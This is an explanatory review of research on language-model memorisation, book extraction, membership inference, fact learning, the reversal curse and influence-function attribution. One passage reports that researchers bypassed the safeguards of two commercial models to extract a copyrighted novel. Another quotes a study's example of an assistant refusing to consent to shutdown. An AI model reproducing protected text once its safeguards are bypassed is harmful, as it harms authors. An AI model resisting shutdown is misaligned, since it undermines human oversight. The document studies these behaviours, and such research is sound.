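Models are more likely to reproduce texts that appear many times in the training data, and larger models reproduce more than smaller ones. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) found that extraction rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies, the size of the model and the length of the prompt, so each tenfold increase in one of them adds roughly the same amount. When the researchers repeated the analysis on other model families, the effect of size held up well, but the effect of repetition was less regular because of peculiarities in the training sets.

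*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) controlled how often models saw each book during training, from 1 to 128 times. A model with one billion weights needed about 64 exposures before it could recall substantial passages word for word, and models with three and eight billion weights needed fewer.

A model can memorise text that appears only once in its training data. Morris and colleagues' model memorised its Japanese sequences from a set without duplicates, although it read that set more than once. Removing duplicate files still leaves some repetition, because a famous passage also appears in reviews, study guides and lists of quotations.

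### Whole books

Average extraction rates are low. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) sampled sequences at random from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, and found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of the sequences. Copyright disputes are usually about particular works, so the researchers also examined 200 of the books individually, using 14 models with public weights. They chose half of these books at random and the rest deliberately, including popular titles and books by authors who were suing Meta.

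The researchers tested a 100-token stretch of each book, moved forward ten characters and tested again, until they reached the end. Coverage is the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one 50-token continuation whose probability is above a chosen threshold. This table compares *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of those authors, Richard Kadrey. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

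| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% or more | Coverage at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% |

As with *Sandman Slim*, coverage was below 2% for most of the 200 books, even at a threshold of 0.1%. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised several books almost completely, including George Orwell's *1984*. Coverage also varied widely between models of similar size from different developers. For Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, it was 49% in Llama 3.1 70B, 6% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% in DeepSeek V1 67B. So a book's presence in the training data is a poor guide to whether a model has stored it.

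The result also depends on how much of the book the prompt includes. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prompts to nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. For other books, long prompts made little difference, and some passages never became extractable.

High coverage shows that a model can produce each piece of a book when given the piece before it. To test whether a model could produce a whole book, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening characters of *Harry Potter*, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it continue from its own output. Their software supplied chapter headings but no more of the story. The model generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The differences were mostly in formatting and in British or American spelling. The researchers describe this as an extreme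 case, but it still refutes any general claim that language models contain only statistical patterns and no copies, whether or not such a copy counts as one legally.

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried something similar on four commercial models in August and September 2025. They had no access to the weights or probabilities, and apart from a short opening snippet they gave the models no text from the books. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

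| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

Gemini and Grok continued the text when asked directly. Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, and GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. Its 4% therefore measures only what it produced before refusing, and its weights may hold much more. The settings also differed between models, so the table is not a ranking.

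Claude reproduced more than 94% of this book and of three others: *1984* and two out-of-copyright novels, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. For the eleven books still in copyright, most attempts recovered 10% or less, even though the researchers had mostly picked books that Llama was known to have memorised. As a check, they tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training cut-offs, and none could continue even its opening. All four models are now old, and these results don't measure how much their successors store.

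Some text stored in a model's weights is almost impossible to extract. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* and on a later book of his that the model could not have seen. They counted a passage of *The Da Vinci Code* as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any original 50-token passage in the later book. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts at each passage.

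The gap is so large because the baselines are tiny, ranging from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ for the books tested. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce with 95% confidence. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues propose calling a text "extractably memorized" only if someone could produce it within a realistic number of attempts.

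The 68.5% figure is less certain than the 12.3% figure. A model trained on many reviews and summaries of *The Da Vinci Code* may predict the book's sentences better than those of a new novel, even where it has not stored the wording. That could explain some passages just above the baseline. But 55.6% of the book was still above a threshold 100,000 times higher, so this effect would have to be very large to explain the whole result.

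### Does reproducing a text show that it was in the training data?

A model can sometimes complete a text word for word even when its training data contained no exact copy. This complicates the usual argument from extraction, which is that a long, distinctive text can't come out of a model by chance and so must have gone in during training. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens and found about 150,000 sequences of 50 tokens whose second half it could produce exactly when given the first. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete about 40% of them.

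The researchers found an explanation in the remaining training data, which contained a near-duplicate of every such sequence they looked up, perhaps with different punctuation or a slightly different beginning. Near-duplicates of this kind are common. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with another model, and many of the sequences that model had memorised were software licences and other boilerplate, which circulates in many slightly different versions.

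Liu and colleagues then filtered more strictly, deleting any stretch that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target sequence. Models could still complete about 1% of the sequences, and more of these than before were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, that a model could continue without having seen them. They found no case of a model independently producing a piece of original writing.

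They also showed that someone could exploit a definition based on exact overlap. They took a post by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that was too recent to be in the models' training data, made up to 2,000 copies with about half the tokens replaced at random, and fine-tuned models on the copies. Together the copies contained the whole post, though none contained a long run of it, and even a model with half a billion weights learned to complete the post word for word. Under a definition that requires an exact match, a developer who trained on such copies could truthfully say that the post was not in the training data.

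Morris and colleagues argue that outputting a training passage does not necessarily prove that a model memorised it. When they trained models on a large enough set of deduplicated text, the models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so they attribute all the remaining successes to generalisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that the supposedly unseen text may have contained near-duplicates of the training text, and that the failure of one test is not evidence against another test that has a proper baseline.

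The two sides differ more in their wording than in their evidence. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues asked for 25 tokens and Morris and colleagues asked for 32, both short of the usual 50 and far short of the thousands of words that Ahmed and colleagues recovered. Neither Liu's nor Morris's team has an example of a model producing a long passage of original prose without having trained on that passage or close variants of it. Similarly, when Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B on a 2025 novel, published after the model was trained, no 50-token continuation had a probability above one in 10¹⁵, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

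When a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage, it is therefore strong evidence that the passage, or something very close to it, was in the training data. It is weaker evidence of which source the passage came from. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books, but it could complete a few passages of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These passages were quotations, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama, and the model had very probably learned them from other sources.

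### Texts that a model does not reproduce

Models never reproduce most of their training texts word for word, so researchers have looked for subtler signs that a model was trained on a text. A membership inference test uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given text was in its training data. Training lowers the model's error on the texts it uses, so the simplest test classes a text as a member if the model's error on it falls below a cut-off.

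The test works when the training set is small relative to the model. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 19 million short sequences, and the test scored 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With 171 million sequences, the score fell to 0.55. They used many such experiments to derive a formula that predicts the score from the ratio of the model's capacity to the size of the training set. The formula predicts a score of 0.5 for any model trained on 100 or more tokens per weight. The model with 8 billion weights was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per weight.

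The average text leaves too little trace to show whether it was in the training data. If that model spread its capacity evenly, a 500-token article would get about one bit. The error on an ordinary article also depends far more on how predictable its writing is than on whether the model was trained on it, so a clichéd new article can easily have a lower error than an unusual one from the training data.

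A better test can correct for some of this. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, applied one of the strongest methods available to models with up to a billion weights. The method involves training many additional models to learn how a model responds to each text when the text is in its training data and when it isn't. It beat guessing, but in practical settings, given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the test would rank the training text higher less than 70% of the time. The method also takes too much computation to use on the largest models.

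These limits apply to single, typical texts. A test that combines many passages from the same source has more evidence, and a text with rare words or many copies may be easy to detect. In some of Morris and colleagues' small models, the membership test scored 0.97 when no text could be extracted, so a test can detect that a text was in the training data even if the model can't reproduce it. When membership and extraction tests are both negative, the text may still have been in the training data. The only reliable way to check is to search the data, which most developers do not publish.

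## If a fact was in the training data, does the model know it?

A few developers publish all the text they used to train a model. Researchers can search that text for the answer to a question and then ask the model the same question. Models fail on many questions whose answers are in their training data, and they sometimes answer questions even when no training document contains the answer.

### Questions that the training data answers

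In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) made this comparison for nanochat, a family of small open models whose pre-training text is a public collection of 97 million educational web documents. They used two standard sets of questions, 3,610 from Google searches and 10,570 about Wikipedia passages. For each question, they retrieved the 100 documents that best matched its words and searched them for the correct answer. Some matches were coincidences. For example, South Carolina is the answer to a question about who won a women's college basketball title, but one document mentioned South Carolina only to report another team's loss to it in October. They therefore used a second language model to check the text around each match and reject matches that did not answer the question.

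By this test, the training data contained answers to 66.2% of the Google questions and 70.9% of the Wikipedia ones. The researchers asked nanochat models these questions, first without documents and then with about 200 words from a training document that contained the answer. The table gives the best score for each model size, counting only responses that contain a correct answer word for word.

| Model size | Google, closed-book | Google, with passage | Wikipedia, closed-book | Wikipedia, with passage |
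|---|---|---|---|---|
| 561 million weights | 0.4% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| 1.9 billion | 19.8% | 51.6% | 12.2% | 48.3% |
| 2.2 billion | 25.0% | 50.3% | 16.7% | 51.2% |

Without documents, even the largest models missed three quarters of the Google questions, although their training data contained all the answers. But they also missed about half when given a passage containing the answer, so some of their closed-book errors may come from a general weakness at answering questions. The smallest models could hardly use the passages, so we can learn little from their closed-book scores about what they store.

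When the search found the answer in the training data, one of the 1.9-billion-weight models scored 19.6% for Google and 11.4% for Wikipedia. When the search did not find it, the model scored 0.8% and 1.5%. For questions like these, the model rarely answered correctly unless the answer was in its training data, and it usually answered incorrectly even when it was.

Prior exposure also seemed to help when the model had a relevant passage to read. With the original Wikipedia passage in the context, the best model answered 72.1% of the questions that could also be answered from its training data and 61.0% of the others. But the gap was only about four points when a language model graded the answers more flexibly. The two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty.

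### How often a fact appears

Gu and colleagues also counted how many documents contained the answer to each question. For all but the smallest models, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high on questions with more than 50 such documents as on questions with one to five. Accuracy rose less steeply with the number of documents when the models had a passage to read, especially on the Wikipedia questions.

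Mentions of a fact are hard to count. "Buffalo" can be a city, an animal or a football team, and an article about the team may call it "the Bills" or just "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) used software to label the people, places and other things mentioned throughout English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions. This produced about 400 million labelled mentions of more than seven million entities. At least 97% of the passages they retrieved with the labels were relevant, regardless of how many they retrieved. When they searched by names and aliases instead, the share of relevant passages fell as low as 27%.

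They then trained 12 models with up to a billion weights on the same text, without showing them the labels. On a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects, accuracy was 7.4% overall, but 66% when the subject and the answer often appeared together in the training data. The number of passages mentioning both predicted accuracy better than the number mentioning either one, or how many people visited the subject's Wikipedia page. Larger models did better on facts with at least 100 such passages, but hardly any better on rarer ones.

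A passage that mentions both France and Paris need not say that Paris is the capital, so these counts only approximate how often the text states a fact. Frequent mentions also didn't guarantee that the model would know a fact. As training continued, the model lost some facts it had already learned, including 5.2% of those with more than 1,000 joint mentions, while it learned 8% of the facts with ten or fewer. The common facts it got right tended to come from passages that named both entities explicitly, using "Donald Trump" rather than "the 47th president", for example. This is a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing whether it is causal by replacing indirect mentions with names.

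In much larger models, frequency seems to affect recall more than storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-visited and least-visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages, counting a fact as encoded if a model could complete it in its original context. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the obscure ones. Without intermediate reasoning, it could recall 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded obscure ones. Reasoning added 11 percentage points for popular facts and 20 for obscure ones.

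### Text that a model can recite but not use

Frequent facts also tend to appear in many different wordings, so these studies can't show whether repetition or variety matters more. Allen-Zhu and Li separated the two in an earlier paper in their series (2023), using the same kind of invented biographies as in their capacity experiments.

Researchers wrote one biography for each of 100,000 people, with six sentences in a fixed order. One biography says that Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, attended MIT, studied communications and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. The researchers trained a small model on these biographies, showing it each one hundreds of times. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach it the format, and asked it the same kinds of questions about the other half.

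The model had memorised the biographies almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy when it processed one. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, but still got only 33% of them right. A model with 682 million weights, trained on every biography 1,350 times, also scored close to zero.

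Varying the text solved the problem, with the same model and training settings:

| Training text for each person | Accuracy on the second half |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, facts always in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each with its sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, they trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's hidden state at different points in a biography. When the model had seen only one biography per person, the classifier did no better than chance at predicting the employer from the hidden state after the person's name. It succeeded only at the words immediately before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned which employer follows a particular birth date, city, university and subject, rather than which employer goes with Anya Briar Forger. A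 question contains only the name, so the model could not find the answer. When the model had trained on five shuffled versions of each biography, the classifier could predict all six facts from the hidden state after the name with nearly 100% accuracy.

Extracting a text from a model doesn't show that the model can answer questions about it. That ability may also depend on other training documents. When Allen-Zhu and Li included several varied biographies of some people in the training data, accuracy improved for people who still had only one biography. Including questions and answers about half the people from the start of training, rather than adding them afterwards, raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%.

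This experiment uses artificial data and models that are tiny by current standards. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses similar biographies, cites evidence that small models trained on them store and use knowledge much as large models do. Even so, the web states most well-known facts in many ways, so a failure this complete is more likely for a fact that appears on a single page, or on many identical copies of it.

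### The reversal curse

Rewording does not help if every version mentions the two halves of a fact in the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on facts about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings. The results depended almost entirely on the order:

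| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When the name had come before the description in training, a model given the description was no more likely to produce the correct name than a random name from the same dataset. The researchers tried other models and settings, and added other facts that appeared in both orders, but the failure remained. A model can easily answer a question about B when "A is B" is in its prompt, but training on the same sentence does not give it that ability.

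*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines the reversal curse as a model's failure to get from B to A using the inverse relation R⁻¹, after training on data in which A stands in relation R to B. If R is "is the mother of", for example, R⁻¹ is "is the child of". This is more exact than the usual summary, that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". The usual summary is slightly misleading because "B is A" can be false when "A is B" is true, as with "a platypus is a mammal".

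The reversal curse probably arises because models learn to predict the next token. Training on "Uriah Hawthorne composed 'Abyssal Melodies'" teaches a model to predict the title after the name, but does not directly teach it to predict the name after the title. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama, a next-token model, scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by also training on text in reverse word order while keeping names intact. They argue that the problem remains even with trillions of training tokens because most facts are rare.

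Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about 1,000 real celebrities and their parents. It named the parent 79% of the time when given the celebrity, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent. For example, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as her son. The researchers treat this result as tentative because they didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data.

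More recent models do much better. Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 on facts that it encoded. Without intermediate reasoning, it recalled 82.9% of them in the order of the source text and 74% in reverse. Reasoning reduced this gap from nine points to two. In multiple-choice tests, none of the 13 models studied did clearly worse on reverse questions, and nine did better. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the connection in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse.

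That conclusion may be too strong. If a multiple-choice question asks which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club and lists Oasis as an option, a model can start from Oasis and check where it first played, which is the direction it learned. A model that reasons in writing can do the same with candidates it generates. The web also states many facts in both orders, whereas Berglund and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models only on facts that had appeared in one order. So these results show that the reversal curse now causes fewer errors on Wikipedia facts, but not that GPT-5 or its successors can reverse a fact that appeared in only one order.

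### Facts that no document states

A model can also answer questions by combining facts from separate documents. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model can answer "Camilo José Cela" immediately, without writing down that the year was 1989. It's unlikely that any document contains this exact combination. Evans calls this out-of-context reasoning because the reasoning needed to reach the answer does not appear in the context.

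Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could infer a fact from thousands of separate clues. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction between each coded city and known cities, for example, that City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so no single statement came close to identifying the coded city.

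One distance places the unknown city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. A second distance, from another city, gives a second circle that usually crosses the first at two points, and a third can show which point is right. The fine-tuning data contained about 5,000 statements for each city, with small errors added to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised. The data never named Paris as the answer, so the model had to identify it by combining the distances with the geography already in its weights.

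When the researchers asked which city a code name stood for, the models gave the correct name 56% of the time on average. The models could also use the answer to choose a common food in the unknown city, giving the correct option an average probability of 57% when the other options were foods from neighbouring countries. Putting up to 200 of the statements in GPT-3.5's context instead did not work, though the researchers did not let it write out its reasoning.

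In another task, GPT-3.5 was trained on individual inputs and outputs of a function, such as *f*(19) = 6, and could then write the function's definition (divide by three and round down). It could also work backwards from an output to an input, though it had trained only in the forward direction. Unlike the link between "Abyssal Melodies" and Uriah Hawthorne, this reversal follows a general rule, and Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse did not prevent it because the model already knew how to invert simple functions.

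GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. But results were unreliable for more complicated hidden facts, and the training sets made inference unusually easy by including thousands of examples about a few unknowns. In ordinary training data, the clues would be scattered among unrelated documents. The researchers thought it unlikely that models at the time could infer anything dangerous this way, but the possibility matters to developers who filter hazardous documents out of training data.

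Later experiments found related abilities in newer models, mostly involving behaviour rather than geography. Evans describes a model that called itself "risk-loving" after learning to choose risky financial options, though its training examples never mentioned risk. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that was trained to give 19th-century names for birds and began to act more generally as if it lived in the 19th century.

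*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an experiment in which a model was trained on the statement that an invented chatbot, Pangolin, speaks German, and then replied in German when prompted as Pangolin. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) later tested the reverse, inferring a cause from its effects. Given examples of a chatbot's replies, GPT-4o could infer which of the chatbots described in its earlier training had produced them. The effect did not appear for every behaviour, and the smaller GPT-4o mini did not show it. Neither experiment tests whether a model can piece together a long technical procedure.

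### Removing the documents that support a fact

Deleting the documents that support a fact may not remove the fact from a model's knowledge if the model can infer it or learn it from indirect mentions. *Under the Influence* (2026) compared models trained on a full corpus with models trained without the documents that supported a set of test facts. On multiple-choice questions about those facts, filtering lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points for models trained on web text and 3.2 points for models trained on Wikipedia.

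The changes in individual answers make this result harder to interpret. Of the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supported, the full model got 261 right that the filtered model got wrong. The net loss was only 3.2 points, so the filtered model must have got about 160 right that the full model got wrong. Much of the difference in both directions could therefore be chance. Both kinds of model also scored poorly on the benchmark as a whole, so the full model may not have learned many of these facts. The filter may also have missed some relevant documents.

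Gu and colleagues' models scored about 1% on questions that the training data did not answer, which seems to point the other way. But those models had to produce the answers themselves, and it's very hard to guess an arbitrary name or date without a source. With multiple-choice questions, a model can often use related knowledge, for example by choosing a country that suits a person's name.

A list of training documents is better evidence of whether a model knows arbitrary details than of whether it knows facts that follow from other facts, but it can't settle either question. The model may be unable to use a fact stated in the documents, or may have inferred one that is missing from them. An auditor with all the training data would still need to question the model, using several wordings and asking about each fact in both directions.

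## Can an answer be traced to the training documents that caused it?

Searching the training data shows whether a model could have learned a fact from it, but not which documents produced a particular answer. Suppose a model gives 1916 as Claude Shannon's birth year, and 300 of its training documents include that date. The model may have learned the date from some of them, while others may have had no effect because they came after it had already learned the date. The answer may also depend on documents that never mention Shannon, such as biographies of other people from which the model learned how to state a birth date.

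Researchers usually define the cause of an answer by a counterfactual, a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, define the effect of a single document like this:

leave-one-out effect = query loss after training on everything − query loss after training on everything except the document

Training-data attribution estimates a document's effect on the query loss, which is how much training on the document changed that loss. The query is the question together with the answer that needs explaining, and the query loss is the model's error on that answer, measured as the negative natural logarithm of the answer's probability. If the answer has a probability of 60%, and would have had 50% without the document, the loss is 0.51 instead of 0.69 and the effect is −0.18. A negative effect means the document made the answer more likely.

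Measuring each document's effect on an answer directly would take one new training run for every document. Training also involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models, and that variation can hide a small effect.

Facts that appear in many documents are harder to trace. If 300 documents give Shannon's birth year, removing any one of them will hardly change the answer, although removing all 300 might well make the model forget the date. Researchers can measure the effect of removing a group of documents instead, but there are far too many possible groups to test them all. Most methods therefore assume that a group's effect is the sum of its members' effects. That assumption fails in the Shannon example, because the 300 small effects add up to much less than the effect of removing all the documents together.

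### The influence function

Since the 1970s, statisticians have been able to estimate the effect of removing a data point without refitting the model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) explains how this approach applies to language models. The method estimates how the model would change if a document counted very slightly more or less in training, rather than being deleted.

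Let θ stand for the model's weights, L(z, θ) for the loss on a document z, and J(θ) for the average loss over all N training documents. Training looks for the weights θ* that make J as small as possible. Now add a small extra amount ε of document z, so that training minimises

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Each document already contributes 1/N to the average, so ε = −1/N removes z and ε = 1/N adds a second copy. At the new minimum, the gradient is zero. (The gradient, written ∇, is the list of slopes that show how fast the loss changes as each weight changes.) So:

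∇J(θ) + ε ∇L(z, θ) = 0

The best weights depend on ε. Differentiating the equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of the second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ*. Solving for the change in the weights gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The last step is to multiply by the gradient of the query loss, which converts a change in the weights into a change in the answer:

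change in query loss ≈ −ε ∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The document's gradient gives the direction in which training on the document moves the weights. The inverse Hessian reduces movement that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. The query's gradient shows whether the resulting change in the weights affects this answer.

We can test the formula on a model with a single weight, θ, that always predicts θ. Suppose its training data is 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. With a loss of ½(z − θ)² for each training value z, the best prediction is the mean, 6. If we remove the 10 and train again, the prediction falls by 1, to 5.

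For the influence estimate, the gradient of the loss on 10 is θ − 10 = −4. The second derivative is 1, so H = 1 and dθ/dε = 4. Removing one of the five numbers means ε = −1/5, so the estimate is that θ falls by 0.8.

The estimate is too small because it is linear in ε, while the true change is 4ε/(1 + ε). It doesn't account for the mean now being taken over four numbers instead of five. With a million numbers instead of five, the same error would be about one part in a million. The error therefore hardly matters when removing a single document from a large training set, but it would matter when removing a fifth of the data.

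The formula can also estimate the effect on a query's loss. If the query is the number 7, its loss at θ = 6 is 0.5 and its gradient is −1. The loss at θ = 5 is 2, so the true change is 1.5, while the estimated change is 0.8. The estimate has the right sign but is only about half the true size, because the query loss is also curved.

### From one weight to billions

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. The formula also requires a gradient for every training document, and each gradient has an entry for every weight.

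The derivation also assumes that there is one best set of weights and that training has reached it. Large networks have many sets of weights that fit the training data equally well, and developers normally stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have no inverse, and the formula no longer has an obvious meaning.

Grosse and colleagues deal with this by estimating something slightly different: how the finished model's weights would shift to fit the document a little better, with a penalty for changing the weights or the model's outputs on its other training data. This has a definite answer even for a half-trained model, but it describes a small adjustment to an existing model rather than a different training history. The researchers expect it to miss cases in which a model reorganises during training. They checked that their calculations matched the adjusted quantity,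 but left open how well that quantity matches the effect of real training.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" makes the Hessian manageable by treating each layer of the network as independent and approximating each layer's part of the matrix with two much smaller matrices. This allowed analysis of models with up to 52 billion weights, although the search covered only a fraction of the training data.

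In the best-known example from Grosse and colleagues, an assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America. For the 52-billion-weight model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer called Hal questions its crew's decision to leave. Grosse and colleagues conclude that larger models generalise more abstractly. They also found that a passage had significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. This fits the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues reported the same year using a different method.

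Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, were able to search a complete training set. Their model had 8 billion weights, and its training data was a collection of 365 million web passages with more than 160 billion tokens. Their method, TrackStar, works in five steps:

1. It calculates the gradient for each passage and divides each entry by its typical size, so that a few habitually large entries don't dominate.
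2. It compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are.
3. It applies an approximate Hessian, small enough to invert, that also plays down whatever all the test questions have in common, such as their wording.
4. It scales every result to the same length, because long passages tend to have large gradients whatever their content.
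5. It multiplies the passage's numbers by the query's, entry by entry, and adds up the products.

The last step is the same operation Lewis and colleagues' retrieval system used to find relevant Wikipedia passages, but here the numbers describe how a passage affects the weights instead of what it is about. The compressed gradients took up 87 terabytes. TrackStar needs to calculate them only once and can reuse them for every new query.

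Bayesian influence functions, a later method, do not require the Hessian. They sample many slightly altered versions of the trained weights and measure whether the losses on the document and the query rise and fall together.

Another approach uses the symmetry of the influence formula, which gives the same result if the document and the query are swapped. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) take a sentence a model generated and train one copy of the model towards it and another away from it. They count the training texts whose loss differs most between the two copies as the most influential.

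*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single query with a direction in the model's internal calculations that represents a concept. This suits a developer who wants to know which data made a model behave badly in general, because searching from one example of bad behaviour can turn up documents that merely share its phrasing. The paper reports results comparable to those of ordinary influence functions, and a simplified version runs more than ten times faster.

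Dagli and colleagues' method, STRIDE, tests training examples in groups, much as a laboratory can find a few infected blood samples among thousands by testing mixtures. It assigns each example to several overlapping groups. For each group, it learns a small correction to the model's output that imitates the effect of extra training on that group. To explain an answer, it applies each correction in turn, records how the query loss changes, and looks for the smallest set of influential examples that would account for all the changes. In the largest experiment, 1,000 groups covered 11.4 million examples.

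This works only if few examples have much influence. The mathematical guarantee the researchers cite would cover about 50 influential examples in that experiment. They report that their estimates concentrate on a small fraction of the data, but Grosse and colleagues found influence spread over many passages.

### Do the scores predict what retraining would do?

An attribution score is a prediction about retraining, so the most direct test is to retrain. The linear datamodeling score does this with random subsets of the data, because removing one document at a time would have effects too small to measure. The procedure is:

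1. Choose many random subsets of the training data and train a model on each.
2. Record each model's loss on the query.
3. Predict the effect of each subset by adding up the attribution scores of its documents.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the results.

A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order was no better than random. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *DATE-LM* that computing this score takes hundreds of training runs, which rules it out for large models. Dagli and colleagues used 256 subsets and 500 queries for models with 286 million to 1.38 billion weights. The table shows the range of average scores over the four model sizes.

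| Method | What it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Shared words, with rare words counting more | 0.08–0.10 |
| GTE | Similarity of meaning | 0.10–0.13 |
| LoGRA | Gradients and an approximate Hessian | 0.11–0.13 |
| AirRep | Text comparison trained on the effects of data subsets | 0.14–0.16 (three smaller models) |
| STRIDE | Simulated effects of data subsets | 0.16–0.18 |

STRIDE did best, but its rank correlation of 0.17 explains only about 3% of the variation in the ranks. Counting shared words, which ignores the model, did about half as well. Some of the shortfall comes from randomness in training, which no method could predict. The scores also varied so much between queries that the predictions were probably useless for some answers. At this accuracy, a researcher could use attribution to list documents worth examining, but not to establish that a particular document caused a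 particular answer.

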